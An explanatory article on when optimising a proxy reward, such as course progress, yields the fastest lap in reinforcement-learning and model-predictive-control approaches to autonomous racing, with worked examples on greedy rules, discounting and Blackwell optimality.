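# When Optimising a Proxy Reward Gives the True Optimum

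## The fastest lap and the simpler problem put in its place

A designer wants a computer program to drive a racing car around a track in the shortest possible time. Designers seldom train such a program on lap time itself. More often they reward it for the distance it gains along the track from one moment to the next, and assume that the driving that gains distance best also gives the fastest lap. Lap time is the true objective, and distance gained is the proxy objective, the simpler quantity that the training optimises instead. The general assumption is that the best solution to the proxy problem also solves the true one. This holds exactly for some proxies and tasks, only roughly for others, and sometimes fails badly.

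The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. People also replace a goal with a simpler one outside racing. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look selective and climb the rankings.

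### Why designers set lap time aside

The lap time is known only once the car has crossed the line. The simulated motorcycle in *Self-Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Superbike Racing in Simulation* (2026) moves in time steps of 0.2 seconds, so an 80-second lap contains 400 decisions. If the lap was slow, the time alone doesn't show whether the program braked too late at the third corner or left the ninth too cautiously. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky in 1961 and describe it as learning, from finite experience, how much an action influenced an outcome.

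An untrained driver rarely finishes a lap, so for a long time there may be no lap time to learn from. In *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Steinweg and colleagues, 2021), most of the drone's early training flights ended in a crash into a gate.

A reward is sparse if it comes only at rare events, such as finishing a lap, and dense if it comes at every step. Even a dense reward can be uninformative. A designer could subtract one point for every time step until the car finishes. The total penalty would measure lap time exactly, but the reward at each step would be the same whatever the car did, so a well-driven corner and a botched one would look alike until the end of the lap. A progress reward, equal to the distance gained in one step, distinguishes them almost at once, because a car that leaves the corner faster covers more metres in the next few steps.

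Bári (2025), in *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments*, derives the progress reward from a habit of human drivers. Many racing cars have a dashboard display that shows how many seconds the driver is ahead of or behind a reference lap, and drivers watch whether the figure grows or shrinks through a corner. Suppose the reference lap follows the centre line at a constant speed v. It reaches position s at time s/v, so a car that reaches s at time t is behind by t − s/v. Over one time step of length Δt, in which the car gains Δs metres, the deficit shrinks by Δs/v − Δt. Since v and Δt are constants, removing them leaves Δs, the progress made in the step. It is not obvious that removing Δt is harmless, since it is the only term that includes elapsed time.

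Designers acknowledge the substitution. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call course progress a "proxy reward" and use it because lap time is too sparse. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025) gives the same reason. In the time-trial task of *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), set in the game Gran Turismo 7, the default reward is based on course progress, while the evaluation measures the shortest lap time and how many laps remained unfinished after 1,800 seconds.

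These rewards seldom measure progress alone. The superbike reward has twelve weighted terms, including penalties for leaving the track, touching a wall and standing still. *Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning* (2026) restores some of the true objective by adding a bonus to the dense rewards when a car finishes. The bonus shrinks exponentially as the lap time gets further from a precomputed optimum.

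Some racing problems need no proxy. *Benchmarking Learning-Based Formula 1 Race Strategies* (2025) models decisions lap by lap, so a lap time is available after each one. The reward is a constant minus that lap time. Because the number of laps is fixed, the constants add up to the same total for every strategy, and the strategy with the highest total reward has the shortest race time.

### States, actions and returns

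The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For a car, this includes speed and heading as well as position, because two cars at the same point before a corner will move very differently if one is travelling at 100 km/h and the other at 250. An action is what the program chooses in a state, which in racing is usually a steering angle and one number for throttle or brake. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. Training searches among policies. A Markov decision process is a task in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and most of the mathematics of rewards concerns such tasks.

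An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a lap. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with later rewards weighted down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. If a car gains 8, 9 and 10 metres in three steps, its return is 27 with γ = 1 and 8 + 8.1 + 8.1 = 24.2 with γ = 0.9. With γ = 0, only the first 8 metres count. Even values near 1 discount heavily over a long lap. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one.

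An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over any randomness in the task. Several policies can tie for optimal. Which policies are optimal depends on the reward, discount factor and environment, and changing any of them can make a different policy optimal. For instance, Fuchs and colleagues say that course progress closely approximates lap time only if the discount factor is high enough.

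### Three problems under one description

"Minimise the distance to the next point at each step" can mean any of three problems. Let d₀ be the distance to the target at the start and dₜ the distance left after t steps.

The words may describe a single-step rule, under which the car always takes the action that leaves it nearest the target one step later, whatever happens after that. They may also mean finding the policy with the largest return under the progress reward, which is dₜ − dₜ₊₁ for each step. Or they may mean finding the policy with the smallest total penalty, where the penalty is the distance remaining after each step. Suppose the target is 100 metres away and the car covers 10, 20 and 30 metres in three steps. The progress rewards are 10, 20 and 30, and the penalties are 90, 70 and 40. The single-step rule involves no total. The car follows it if no other action would have gained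 more than 10 metres in the first step, 20 in the second or 30 in the third.

These are separate optimisation problems, so a proof that one of them yields the fastest lap does not show that the others do.

"Distance" also needs a definition. Fuchs and colleagues project the car's position onto the centre line of the track and measure along that line. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, measure the straight-line distance from a drone to the centre of the next gate.

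### What it means for a proxy to agree

A designer who asks whether a proxy is "right" may have any of several conditions in mind. The most direct is optimum agreement, which concerns only the top of the ranking and requires that every policy that is best under the proxy is also best under the true objective. Ordering agreement concerns every pair of policies, and requires that the proxy never rank two of them in the opposite order to the true objective. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and true reward that meet this condition "unhackable". In symbols, where J is a policy's expected return, no policies π and π′ may have both J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

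The best policy under a proxy can also be the best under the true reward, even when the other policies rank differently under the two. In the invented example below, the designer scores three policies by the distance they gain in the first 20 seconds.

| Policy | Lap time (true objective, lower is better) | Distance gained in first 20 s (proxy, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76 s | 900 m |
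| Cautious | 80 s | 800 m |
| Reckless | 90 s | 850 m |

The clean policy wins on both scores, so there is optimum agreement. But the proxy ranks the reckless policy above the cautious one, even though the reckless policy takes ten seconds longer to finish the lap (say, because it hits a wall in the last corner). A training run that moves from cautious to reckless driving therefore improves the proxy score while making the car slower. No harm remains if the run goes on to find the clean policy, but if it stops before then, the designer is left with a slower car than before.

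Ordering agreement does not guarantee optimum agreement, because the proxy can tie policies that the true reward ranks differently. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point under the true reward. Suppose the proxy gives points only for the attic and the bedroom. The two rewards never rank a pair of cleaning plans in opposite orders, so they have ordering agreement. Yet a robot that cleans only those two rooms gets the full proxy score and one point less than the true maximum. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, even ordering agreement fails, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Optimum agreement does follow if the two rewards rank all policies identically, ties included. Skalse and Abate (2024) state this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification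 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and add that the converse fails, because two rewards can share their optimal policies and still order the rest differently.

Both kinds of agreement are all-or-nothing, but a designer can often accept less than full agreement. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best achievable value of the true objective. In the table, the cautious policy has a regret of 4 seconds and the reckless one 14. Skalse and Abate divide regret by the gap between the best and worst policies to make tasks with different units comparable. If the table listed every possible policy, the figures would be about 0.29 and 1. A proxy whose best policy laps in 76.1 seconds lacks optimum agreement with lap time, but that policy's regret is only a tenth of a second, which would matter a good deal in a qualifying session but hardly at all for a delivery van.

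### Where a slow lap comes from

If the car is slow after training, the policy that earns the most proxy reward may itself be slow. Better training will then only bring the car closer to that policy. Alternatively, the proxy's best policy may be fast, but the optimiser, the procedure that searches for policies, did not find it. Or the learned policy may be fast in the simulator but slow on the real car, because the real car has less grip or slower brakes.

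Optimisers often fall short of the optimum, so a trained policy is not reliable evidence of which way of driving scores highest on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues cite the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot on which researchers had tested their methods for years. A stronger optimiser then found a cartwheeling gait that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator, which showed that the earlier policies had been far from optimal. The choice of reward also affects what the optimiser finds. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that two rewards with the same set of optimal policies can lead to different learned policies, because some changes to a reward preserve the ranking of policies but alter which ones a fixed amount of training produces.

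A mismatch between training and reality can slow a car even without a proxy. *Track-centric Iterative Learning for Global Trajectory Optimization in Autonomous Racing* (2026) minimises the lap time itself, calculated by cutting the track into short segments, dividing each segment's length by the car's speed there, and adding the results. The solution is still sensitive to errors in the model of the car, which lead to longer laps.

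A known faster policy, such as a recorded human lap, helps to tell a bad proxy from a weak optimiser. If the faster lap has the higher proxy return, the optimiser missed a policy that the proxy ranks above the one it found. If the faster lap has the lower return, the proxy ranks the two in the wrong order. The proxy's optimum may still be right, though. In the table, the cautious policy scores below the reckless one, but the clean policy scores above both. Song, Romero and colleagues separated the effects of optimiser and objective more systematically in their drone experiments. They ran two optimisation methods on one objective, then one method on two objectives, and tested the resulting controllers in simulation, both on the simple flight model used for training and on a more realistic one.

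Optimum agreement rules out a wrong optimum but guarantees nothing about training that stops early. Ordering agreement also covers early stopping, because a gain in proxy return can then never lower the true score. Both properties are established for a particular environment and may not hold if it changes. For example, a proxy that ranks policies correctly on a dry track may rank them wrongly in the rain.

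## When taking the nearest step each time is best

The simplest way to minimise the distance to the next point is to follow the single-step rule. Computer scientists call such a rule greedy because each choice gives the best immediate result and is never reconsidered. It needs no training and very little computation, and on some problems no other rule does better. On a race track, however, a car following it enters the first tight corner much too fast.

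### Time-to-go

Whether the rule works depends on the time-to-go, T(x), which is the least time in which the car can reach the goal from state x. The mathematician Richard Bellman showed in the 1950s that such a quantity obeys a simple equation:

T(x) = Δt + min T(x′)

Here Δt is the length of one time step, the minimum is over every state x′ the car can reach from x in one step, and T is zero at the goal. If a step lasts 0.2 seconds and the car can reach three next states, with times-to-go of 12, 12.4 and 13 seconds, the time-to-go from x is 12.2 seconds. The notes *Reward Shaping* give a more general form, which can use any cost instead of Δt and, where chance affects the next state, uses the average of T over the possible next states instead of T(x′).

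At each step, the fastest driver moves to a next state with the smallest time-to-go T, and the greedy driver moves to one with the smallest distance. The greedy rule is therefore optimal if, in every state, the nearest reachable next states also have the smallest T. Each greedy step then reduces T by exactly Δt, so a car that starts with T = 12.2 seconds arrives after 12.2 seconds, which is by definition the shortest possible time. The condition is also necessary, because if the greedy step from some state leads to a next state without the smallest T, a car starting from that state arrives later than it could have.

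Distance only needs to rank the states that could come next correctly, not every state on the track. The condition holds whenever the time-to-go depends only on distance and never decreases as distance increases.

A designer who knew T could make the greedy rule optimal by setting the cost of each step to Δt + T(x′) − T(x). By Bellman's equation, the best action in any state then has zero cost, and every other action has a cost equal to the time it wastes, so the driver only needs to consider the current step. *Reward Shaping* gives the same result for costs in general. However, this method requires knowing T everywhere, which amounts to having already solved the racing problem.

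### Open space, walls and inertia

A point moves through open space at a constant 5 metres per second, can turn instantly, and starts 100 metres from its target. It needs at least 20 one-second steps to get there. Heading straight for the target leaves 95 metres after the first step, or 19 more steps, while setting off 60 degrees to one side leaves 97.6 metres, or 20 more steps. The number of steps left is the distance in metres divided by five, rounded up. It never falls as the distance grows, so the greedy rule is optimal.

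That result covers a single target. A race has several, and if they are gates with some width, the nearest part of one gate may be a bad place from which to reach the next. Suppose the point starts at (0, 0), must pass through a gate that stretches from (2, 10) to (12, 10), and must then reach (20, 20). If the point moves greedily, it heads for the near edge of the gate and travels a total of 30.8 metres. The straight line to the final target passes through the gate at (10, 10) and is only 28.3 metres long.

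A wall breaks the condition even with one target. Suppose the point starts at (0, 0) and the target is at (10, 0), with a long wall along x = 5 whose nearer end is at (5, 6), and the point is allowed to stand still. The greedy point goes straight to the wall and stays there, 5 metres from the target, because any step along the wall would take it farther away. The shortest way round is 15.6 metres long. If the designer measures distance along the shortest route that avoids the wall, the greedy rule works again, because the time-to-go is the distance divided by the speed, rounded up to a whole step. But someone must first find the shortest route from every position, which is itself an optimisation problem.

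Fuchs and colleagues use distance along the centre line of a track as a substitute that takes little computation. It follows the bends, so a hairpin doesn't trap a car the way the wall traps the point. However, it assigns the same remaining distance to every position across the width of the road. In a half-turn with a centre-line radius of 10 metres on a road 4 metres wide, the centre-line distance is 31.4 metres wherever the point enters, while the shortest route is 25.1 metres from the inside edge and 27.3 from the outside edge. A greedy point gains nothing under this measure by moving to the inside before the turn begins, so it enters the turn in the wrong place.

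Once the car has inertia, no measure of distance is enough, because distance depends only on position and time-to-go also depends on speed. A car braking from speed v with deceleration b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, and (v² − u²)/(2b) metres to slow to speed u. Grip also limits the speed in the corner. The car model in *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (2024), a survey of racing with small-scale cars, requires the sideways force in a turn to stay below the available friction. For a corner of radius R, this means v² < μgR, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

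Let b and μg both be 10 metres per second squared, and let the corner have a radius of 40 metres. The car can then take the corner at up to 20 metres per second (72 km/h). A car approaching at 50 metres per second needs 105 metres to slow to that speed, and one approaching at 30 needs 25. If both are 60 metres from the corner, the slower car can still speed up a little before it brakes, but the faster one cannot avoid leaving the track. The slower car therefore has the shorter time-to-go, even though both cars are the same distance from the target along any route, whereas on a long straight the faster car would have the shorter time-to-go.

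The greedy car gets this wrong at every step of the approach. Suppose it is 110 metres from the corner, travelling at 50 metres per second, and should brake almost at once. Over the next 0.2 seconds, full throttle at 5 metres per second squared would take it 10.1 metres and full braking 9.8. The greedy car accelerates because that takes it 30 centimetres further, and it does the same at each step until it is one step from leaving the track. Even if it had held its speed until then, braking over the last 10 metres would slow it only to 48 metres per second, and at that speed it cannot follow a curve with a radius of less than 230 metres.

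In some simulations, the rule does not even determine the throttle. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2016) uses a simple car model that computes the next position from the current speed, and acceleration changes only the speed. Full throttle and full braking therefore leave the car in the same position after one step, and the positions differ only from the second step on.

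### Looking several steps ahead

The usual repair is to compare plans instead of single actions. A controller considers sequences of N actions and picks the one that minimises

NΔt + T̂(x_N)

where x_N is the state at the end of the plan and T̂, the terminal cost, is an estimate of the time-to-go from there. The controller carries out only the first action, observes the new state and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control, and the length of the plan its horizon.

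If the estimate T̂ is exact, planning one step ahead is enough, by Bellman's equation. If the plan reaches the finish, the estimate doesn't matter. Otherwise, the quality of the plan depends on the estimate. When T̂ is never wrong by more than ε, the chosen plan, followed by perfect driving, takes at most 2ε longer than the best one, because the estimate can be ε too low for the chosen plan and ε too high for the best plan. A car that replans at every step may lose this much time repeatedly. Rosolia, Carvalho and Borrelli (2016) point out in *Autonomous Racing using Learning Model Predictive Control* that the resulting driving need not be optimal for the original problem.

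Some racing controllers leave out the terminal cost and maximise the progress made within the horizon. The horizon must then be long enough to include the corner by the time the car has to brake. In the example above the car needs 3 seconds to slow from 50 to 20 metres per second, so a controller that plans 1 second ahead would still choose full throttle 105 metres from the corner. (Discounting works like a soft horizon, since it makes distant rewards count for less.)

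Model predictive contouring control is a well-known method of this type. Liniger, Domahidi and Morari (2017), in *Optimization-Based Autonomous Racing of 1:43 Scale RC Cars*, adapted it to model cars on an 18.43-metre track. Their controller minimises a sum over the steps of the plan:

q₁ × (contouring error)² + q₂ × (lag error)² − w × progress

It also penalises abrupt changes in the controls, and every plan must obey the car's dynamics and stay on the track. The contouring error is the car's sideways distance from a reference path, here the centre line. To find the car's true progress, the controller would have to search for the nearest point on the path, which is a small optimisation problem inside the large one. To avoid this, it uses an approximate progress variable, and a heavy penalty on the lag error keeps this variable close to the true value.

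Liniger and colleagues compared the contouring controller, which planned 0.8 seconds ahead and lapped in 8.9 to 9.2 seconds, with one that planned 0.35 seconds ahead and lapped in 9.5 to 9.8 seconds. The second controller chose whichever of 95 ready-made trajectories gained the most distance without leaving the track. It tended to steer the car to the outer edge of the road after a curve, because a wider arc allowed more speed and so more progress within 0.35 seconds. That left the car badly placed for the next curve. In a chicane, a quick left-right combination, the car had to slow to nearly 0.5 metres per second, while its speed under the contouring controller never fell below 1 metre per second.

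The horizon explains only part of the difference in lap time. The second controller's ready-made trajectories each held one speed and one turning radius throughout, which would have hurt its performance in a chicane at any horizon. It also couldn't use a longer horizon, because an arc of constant radius soon leaves the track.

The contouring controller's designers gave the contouring error a low weight, but the car still drifted back towards the centre line on one straight and drove a slight S through a section that the other car took in a straight line. Penalising contouring error makes the optimisation easier but has nothing to do with lap time. The penalty's weight is also hard to set. Song and colleagues report that an expert has to tune the balance between progress and path error by hand at the track, and that a poor choice leads to crashes or slow laps, as their drone experiments (discussed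 later) show.

### Earlier laps as an estimate of the time remaining

Rosolia and Borrelli's learning model predictive control takes its terminal cost from laps the car has already driven. After each successful lap, the computer stores every state the car passed through and the number of steps it took to finish from there. On the next lap, every N-step plan must end in a stored state, and the terminal cost is the smallest number of remaining steps recorded for that state. This number can be higher than the fewest steps possible but never lower, because the car has finished from that state in that many steps. Requiring plans to end in stored states also keeps the car safe, because there is at least one known way to reach the finish from each of them.

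The method guarantees that no lap takes longer than the one before. Suppose the last lap took 39 steps. At the start line, the controller could plan to repeat the first N steps of that lap, for a predicted total of 39, so the plan it chooses has a predicted total of at most 39. After each step, it could keep the rest of its plan and add the next recorded action, so the predicted total never rises. The actual lap therefore takes at most 39 steps.

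The argument requires a first lap that stays on the track, which a slow path-following controller can supply, and every lap must start from the same state. It also requires an exact model of the car, because otherwise the car may not end up where the plan predicts. The 2016 theorem assumes that the cost varies continuously with the state, but when the cost is the number of time steps, the cost per step drops abruptly from one to zero at the goal. *Minimum Time Learning Model Predictive Control* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2019) proves the result for completion time itself and extends it to other starting states, provided that the car can reach the stored states within N steps.

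A lap time that never rises can still settle above the minimum. The optimality theorem in the 2016 paper covers strictly convex problems, which have no separate local optima. For other problems, such as racing, Rosolia and Borrelli expect only local optimality, meaning that no small change to the trajectory would make it faster. A car that has learned to pass an obstacle on the left may never switch to the right, even if that is faster, because all the trajectories in between run through the obstacle.

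In the 2016 simulation, a car had to travel 54 units of distance around an elliptical obstacle, starting and finishing at rest. The first run, found by brute-force search, took 39 steps. The next four took 21, 18, 17 and 16, and a further run brought no improvement. A separate solver, started from the final trajectory, reached the same solution. When Rosolia and Borrelli repeated the task with their later method, every version they tried also reached 16 steps. The car accelerated for 8 steps and braked for 8, although the controller planned only 6 steps ahead. In a simpler one-dimensional task, the controller planned 4 steps ahead and the car again braked for 8. The stored runs thus provided information from beyond the planning horizon about how early the car had to brake to stop in the right place.

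Rosolia and colleagues acknowledge that real cars violate the assumption of an exact model. They therefore estimated the car's dynamics from recorded data and tested the controller on one corner in a detailed simulator, where the travel time fell from run to run until it levelled off. In *Learning How to Autonomously Race a Car*, Rosolia and Borrelli (2019) then used a version of the controller that planned 1.2 seconds ahead to drive a real one-tenth-scale car. After two slow laps at constant speed, the lap time fell until it converged after 29 laps. By then the car braked just before the curves, accelerated out of them and reached a sideways acceleration close to 1 g, about the limit of its grip. The theorem does not cover these results, but they suggest that the method can still work when the model is moderately wrong.

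A terminal cost can also introduce errors. According to *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020), an earlier formulation made the car slow down as it approached the finish line, and changing the cost to account for the different lengths of the recorded laps corrected this. On the one-tenth-scale car, Rosolia and Borrelli stored two consecutive laps as a single run, so the recorded states continued past the line.

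### Greedy choice in combinatorial optimisation

Greedy rules have a longer history in problems where one selects items from a finite set. Suppose a planner wants to connect four towns by road as cheaply as possible. The possible roads are AB, which costs 1, BC at 2, AC at 3, CD at 4 and BD at 5. A greedy planner keeps taking the cheapest remaining road that doesn't close a loop. The planner takes AB and BC, skips AC and takes CD, for a total of 7. No other network that connects the towns costs less.

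The greedy choice is safe here because the loop-free sets of roads form a matroid. A matroid is a family of "independent" sets with two main properties. Every subset of an independent set is independent, and if one independent set is smaller than another, some item from the larger can be added to the smaller so that it stays independent. Jack Edmonds proved in 1971 that if each item has a fixed weight, the greedy rule finds an independent set of the greatest total weight in any matroid. Because of the second property, if the best set lacks the heaviest available item, one can swap that item in for a single other item that weighs no more, so starting with the heaviest item never rules out the greatest total.

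Driving lacks this structure. Suppose a set of actions is independent if it keeps the car on the track. A clean lap is then independent, but removing the braking takes the car off the track, so the first property, that every subset of an independent set is independent, fails. The actions also don't have fixed weights, because a second of throttle moves the car further at high speed than at low speed.

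A weaker guarantee applies to problems with diminishing returns. Suppose a circuit has six corners and a broadcaster can choose two of three cameras. Camera A covers corners 2 to 5, camera B covers corners 1 to 3, and camera C covers corners 4 to 6. A greedy broadcaster takes A first, because it covers the most corners, and then gains only one more corner from either B or C, for a total of five. B and C together would have covered all six. Coverage is monotone, meaning that an extra camera never reduces it, and submodular, meaning that a camera adds no more to a large selection than to a smaller one contained in it.

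George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that k greedy choices achieve at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best score possible with k items, for any monotone submodular score that starts at zero. The bound is 75 per cent for two items and falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, as k grows. At any stage, adding all k items of the best selection would close the gap between the current score and the best one. Because returns diminish, at least one of those items would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. Each choice therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap, and k choices leave at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap.

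Braking for a corner violates both conditions. The car that approaches at 50 metres per second must brake for 3 seconds to slow to 20. If it brakes for only one or two seconds, it still leaves the track, and it travels a few metres less than if it had not braked at all. The third second of braking keeps it on the track, so it can drive the rest of the lap.

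## What a summed progress reward optimises

The greedy car leaves the track because it compares only the results of the next step. A program that maximises the return under a progress reward compares whole drives, so it can learn to brake, which gives up a few metres now to avoid a crash that would lose all the metres after it. Whether the best whole drive is also the fastest lap depends on how the return weights early and late metres.

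### Progress rewards cancel

Let dₜ again be the distance left after t steps. Without discounting, three steps of progress reward add up to

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + (d₂ − d₃) = d₀ − d₃

Each intermediate distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. At the end of a lap the remaining distance is zero, so the return is d₀, the length of the course. On a 4,000-metre track, an 80-second lap and a ten-minute lap both earn 4,000. A car that crashes halfway earns 2,000, so the reward distinguishes finishing from crashing. But every completed lap is optimal under this reward, however slow, so optimum agreement fails.

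The same sum shows what happened when Bári removed Δt from the dashboard signal. Over a whole lap of length L and duration T, the rewards Δs/v − Δt add up to L/v − T, a constant minus the lap time. The Δt terms are all equal, but a slower lap has more of them, and they add up to T. Without discounting, removing them leaves only L/v, so the total no longer depends on lap time, which is the true objective.

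Bonuses for events along the way do not restore the incentive to finish quickly. For example, *Dream to Fly* (2025) trains a camera-guided drone with 10 points for each gate and a 4-point penalty for a collision. Every flight that passes all the gates without a collision earns the same bonuses, however long it takes.

If the reward measures distance to gate centres, the total can differ between flights, though still not because of how long they take. In Song and colleagues' 2023 drone experiments, the target switches to the next gate as soon as the drone passes the current one, so the distances cancel only between one switch and the next. Suppose the drone starts 100 metres in front of the first gate, and the second gate is 100 metres to the left of the first. A flight through both centres earns 200. If the drone instead crosses the first gate one metre to the left of its centre, on the inside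 of the turn, it earns 99 on each leg, or 198 in total, although its route is shorter. If it crosses one metre to the right, it earns 99 and then 101, or 200 in total. No crossing point can earn more than the centre, because the direct distance from any point to the next gate is never longer than the distance through the current gate's centre.

Song and colleagues' 2021 reward measures progress along the straight lines joining the gate centres. In the same example, it gives 199 for the inside crossing, 200 for the centre and 201 for the outside. Both rewards therefore favour particular routes through the gates, and neither total includes the flight time.

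### How discounting brings time back

Designers usually discount racing rewards, so a metre gained early counts for more than one gained late. The effect is easier to see in continuous time. Let a reward received after t seconds have weight e^(−bt), where b is the discount rate per second. For time steps of length Δt, this corresponds to a discount factor of γ = e^(−bΔt) per step.

The step length matters as much as γ. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) uses γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.05 seconds, which gives b ≈ 0.2. The weight of a metre of progress then falls to about 37 per cent after five seconds. With steps of 0.2 seconds, the same γ gives b ≈ 0.05, and the same fall takes 20 seconds.

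Suppose the car only moves forward, and let t(s) be the time at which it reaches position s. A short stretch of track ds, reached at time t(s), contributes e^(−b·t(s)) ds to the return. Adding up the whole lap gives the discounted progress

P = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−b·t(s)) ds

The return therefore depends on the arrival time at every point of the track. Integration by parts expresses the same quantity through the distance left at each moment, d(t):

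P = d(0) − b ∫₀ᵀ e^(−bt) d(t) dt

The integral on the right is the car's total discounted penalty when the reward penalises remaining distance. Since d(0) and b are constants, the drive with the most discounted progress also has the smallest discounted penalty. Rewarding the distance gained is therefore equivalent to penalising the distance left, provided that both use the same discount rate.

We can check this with the earlier car, which started 100 metres from its target and covered 10, 20 and 30 metres, by adding a fourth step of 40 metres to reach the target. At γ = 0.9, its discounted progress is 10 + 18 + 24.3 + 29.2 = 81.5. Its penalties are 90, 70, 40 and 0, which discount to a total of 185.4. In discrete time, 1 − γ replaces b, so the formula also gives 100 − 0.1 × 185.4 = 81.5.

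The equality assumes that the car arrives. If it crashes with 60 metres left, the equality holds only if the designer keeps applying the 60-metre penalty at every later step. If the penalties stop at the crash, crashing on the start line gives the lowest total distance penalty but earns no progress reward.

### Average arrival time

Since less discounting means that late metres count for more, one might expect the best drive to approach the fastest lap as b falls to zero. For a single lap that ends at the finish line, it generally does not. When b is small, e^(−bt) is close to 1 − bt, so

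P ≈ L − b ∫₀ᴸ t(s) ds

The integral is L times the average arrival time over all positions on the track. In the limit, optimising the proxy therefore minimises the average arrival time, whereas the lap time is the arrival time at the finish.

The difference is clearer in terms of speed. Lap time is the integral of 1/v(s) over the track, the form used in *Time-optimal Control Strategies for Electric Race Cars with Different Transmission Technologies* (2020). The integral of arrival times is

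∫₀ᴸ t(s) ds = ∫₀ᴸ (L − s)/v(s) ds

The proxy thus weights time lost at position s in proportion to the distance remaining. On a 4,000-metre lap, a tenth of a second lost at the start makes the car late over all 4,000 metres, while a tenth lost 100 metres before the line makes it late over only the last 100. The proxy penalises the first loss 40 times as heavily, although both add a tenth of a second to the lap time.

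This can reverse the ranking of two drivers on a 200-metre course. Driver A covers the first 100 metres in 2.0 seconds and the next 100 in 5.0. Driver B takes 2.5 seconds and then 4.0. Both hold a constant speed within each half. B finishes first, in 6.5 seconds to A's 7.0.

On average, A reaches the points of the first half after 1.0 second and B after 1.25 seconds. In the second half the average is 4.5 seconds for both, because A starts it earlier but drives it more slowly. The integral of arrival times is 100 × 1.0 + 100 × 4.5 = 550 for A and 100 × 1.25 + 100 × 4.5 = 575 for B. The proxy favours the smaller integral, so it ranks A first even though A is the slower driver. In this example, A also has more discounted progress at every positive b, and raising γ towards 1 narrows the gap without closing it.

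If the return stops at the finish line, a high discount factor alone does not guarantee that the faster driver gets the higher return. This qualifies the statement by Fuchs and colleagues that course progress closely approximates lap time if the discount factor is high enough.

But on a long lap, the distortion may be small. Suppose the track continues after the 200 metres and both drivers cover the rest at the same speed. B reaches every further point half a second before A. With b close to zero, 50 extra metres are enough to cancel A's advantage. At b = 0.2 and a speed of 50 metres per second, B needs about 280 extra metres. With light discounting, optimising the proxy is therefore most likely to produce the wrong driving close to the finish.

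A finish bonus has the same effect as extra track covered at the moment the car crosses the line. With b close to zero, a bonus of R points counts as R metres, so B wins if R is above 50. The 10-point finish bonus in the 2023 reward of Song and colleagues would not be enough here.

### Laps without end

If the car keeps lapping, finishing a lap sooner also means it reaches every point on later laps sooner. When all laps are identical, the discounted progress of the endless drive is P/(1 − e^(−bT)). The table gives the two drivers' discounted progress in metres.

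| Discount rate b (per second) | A, one lap | B, one lap | A, endless laps | B, endless laps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76.7 | 69.5 | 79.1 | 72.3 |
| 0.2 | 124.8 | 120.4 | 165.6 | 165.6 |
| 0.05 | 175.2 | 174.0 | 593.3 | 627.0 |

In endless driving, B earns more discounted reward than A once the discount rate b is below about 0.2 per second. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* uses almost exactly that rate, so the two ways of driving would earn nearly the same reward under its settings.

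The limit of this comparison is the average reward, the mean reward per step over an endless run. For identical laps, average progress per second is L/T, which is 28.6 metres for A and 30.8 for B. Since L is fixed, the shortest lap time gives the highest average. Multiplying an endless discounted return by b gives a value that approaches this average as b falls. At b = 0.05, it is already 29.7 for A and 31.4 for B. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) states the corresponding limit for deterministic games, and a lone driver on a predictable track is the one-player case.

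A discount factor γ below 1 can still give the right policy. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that any task with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal, and it also has the highest average reward.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the proof. From any starting state, a policy's discounted return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' returns is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many values. A finite task has finitely many policies that always choose the same action in the same state, and for any γ at least one of them is optimal. Their ranking therefore stops changing above some value of γ, and the top-ranked policy stays optimal for every γ between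 that value and 1.

So the range of discount factors divides into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) points out. If A and B were the only possible policies and steps lasted 0.05 seconds, A would be optimal up to γ ≈ 0.990 and B above that.

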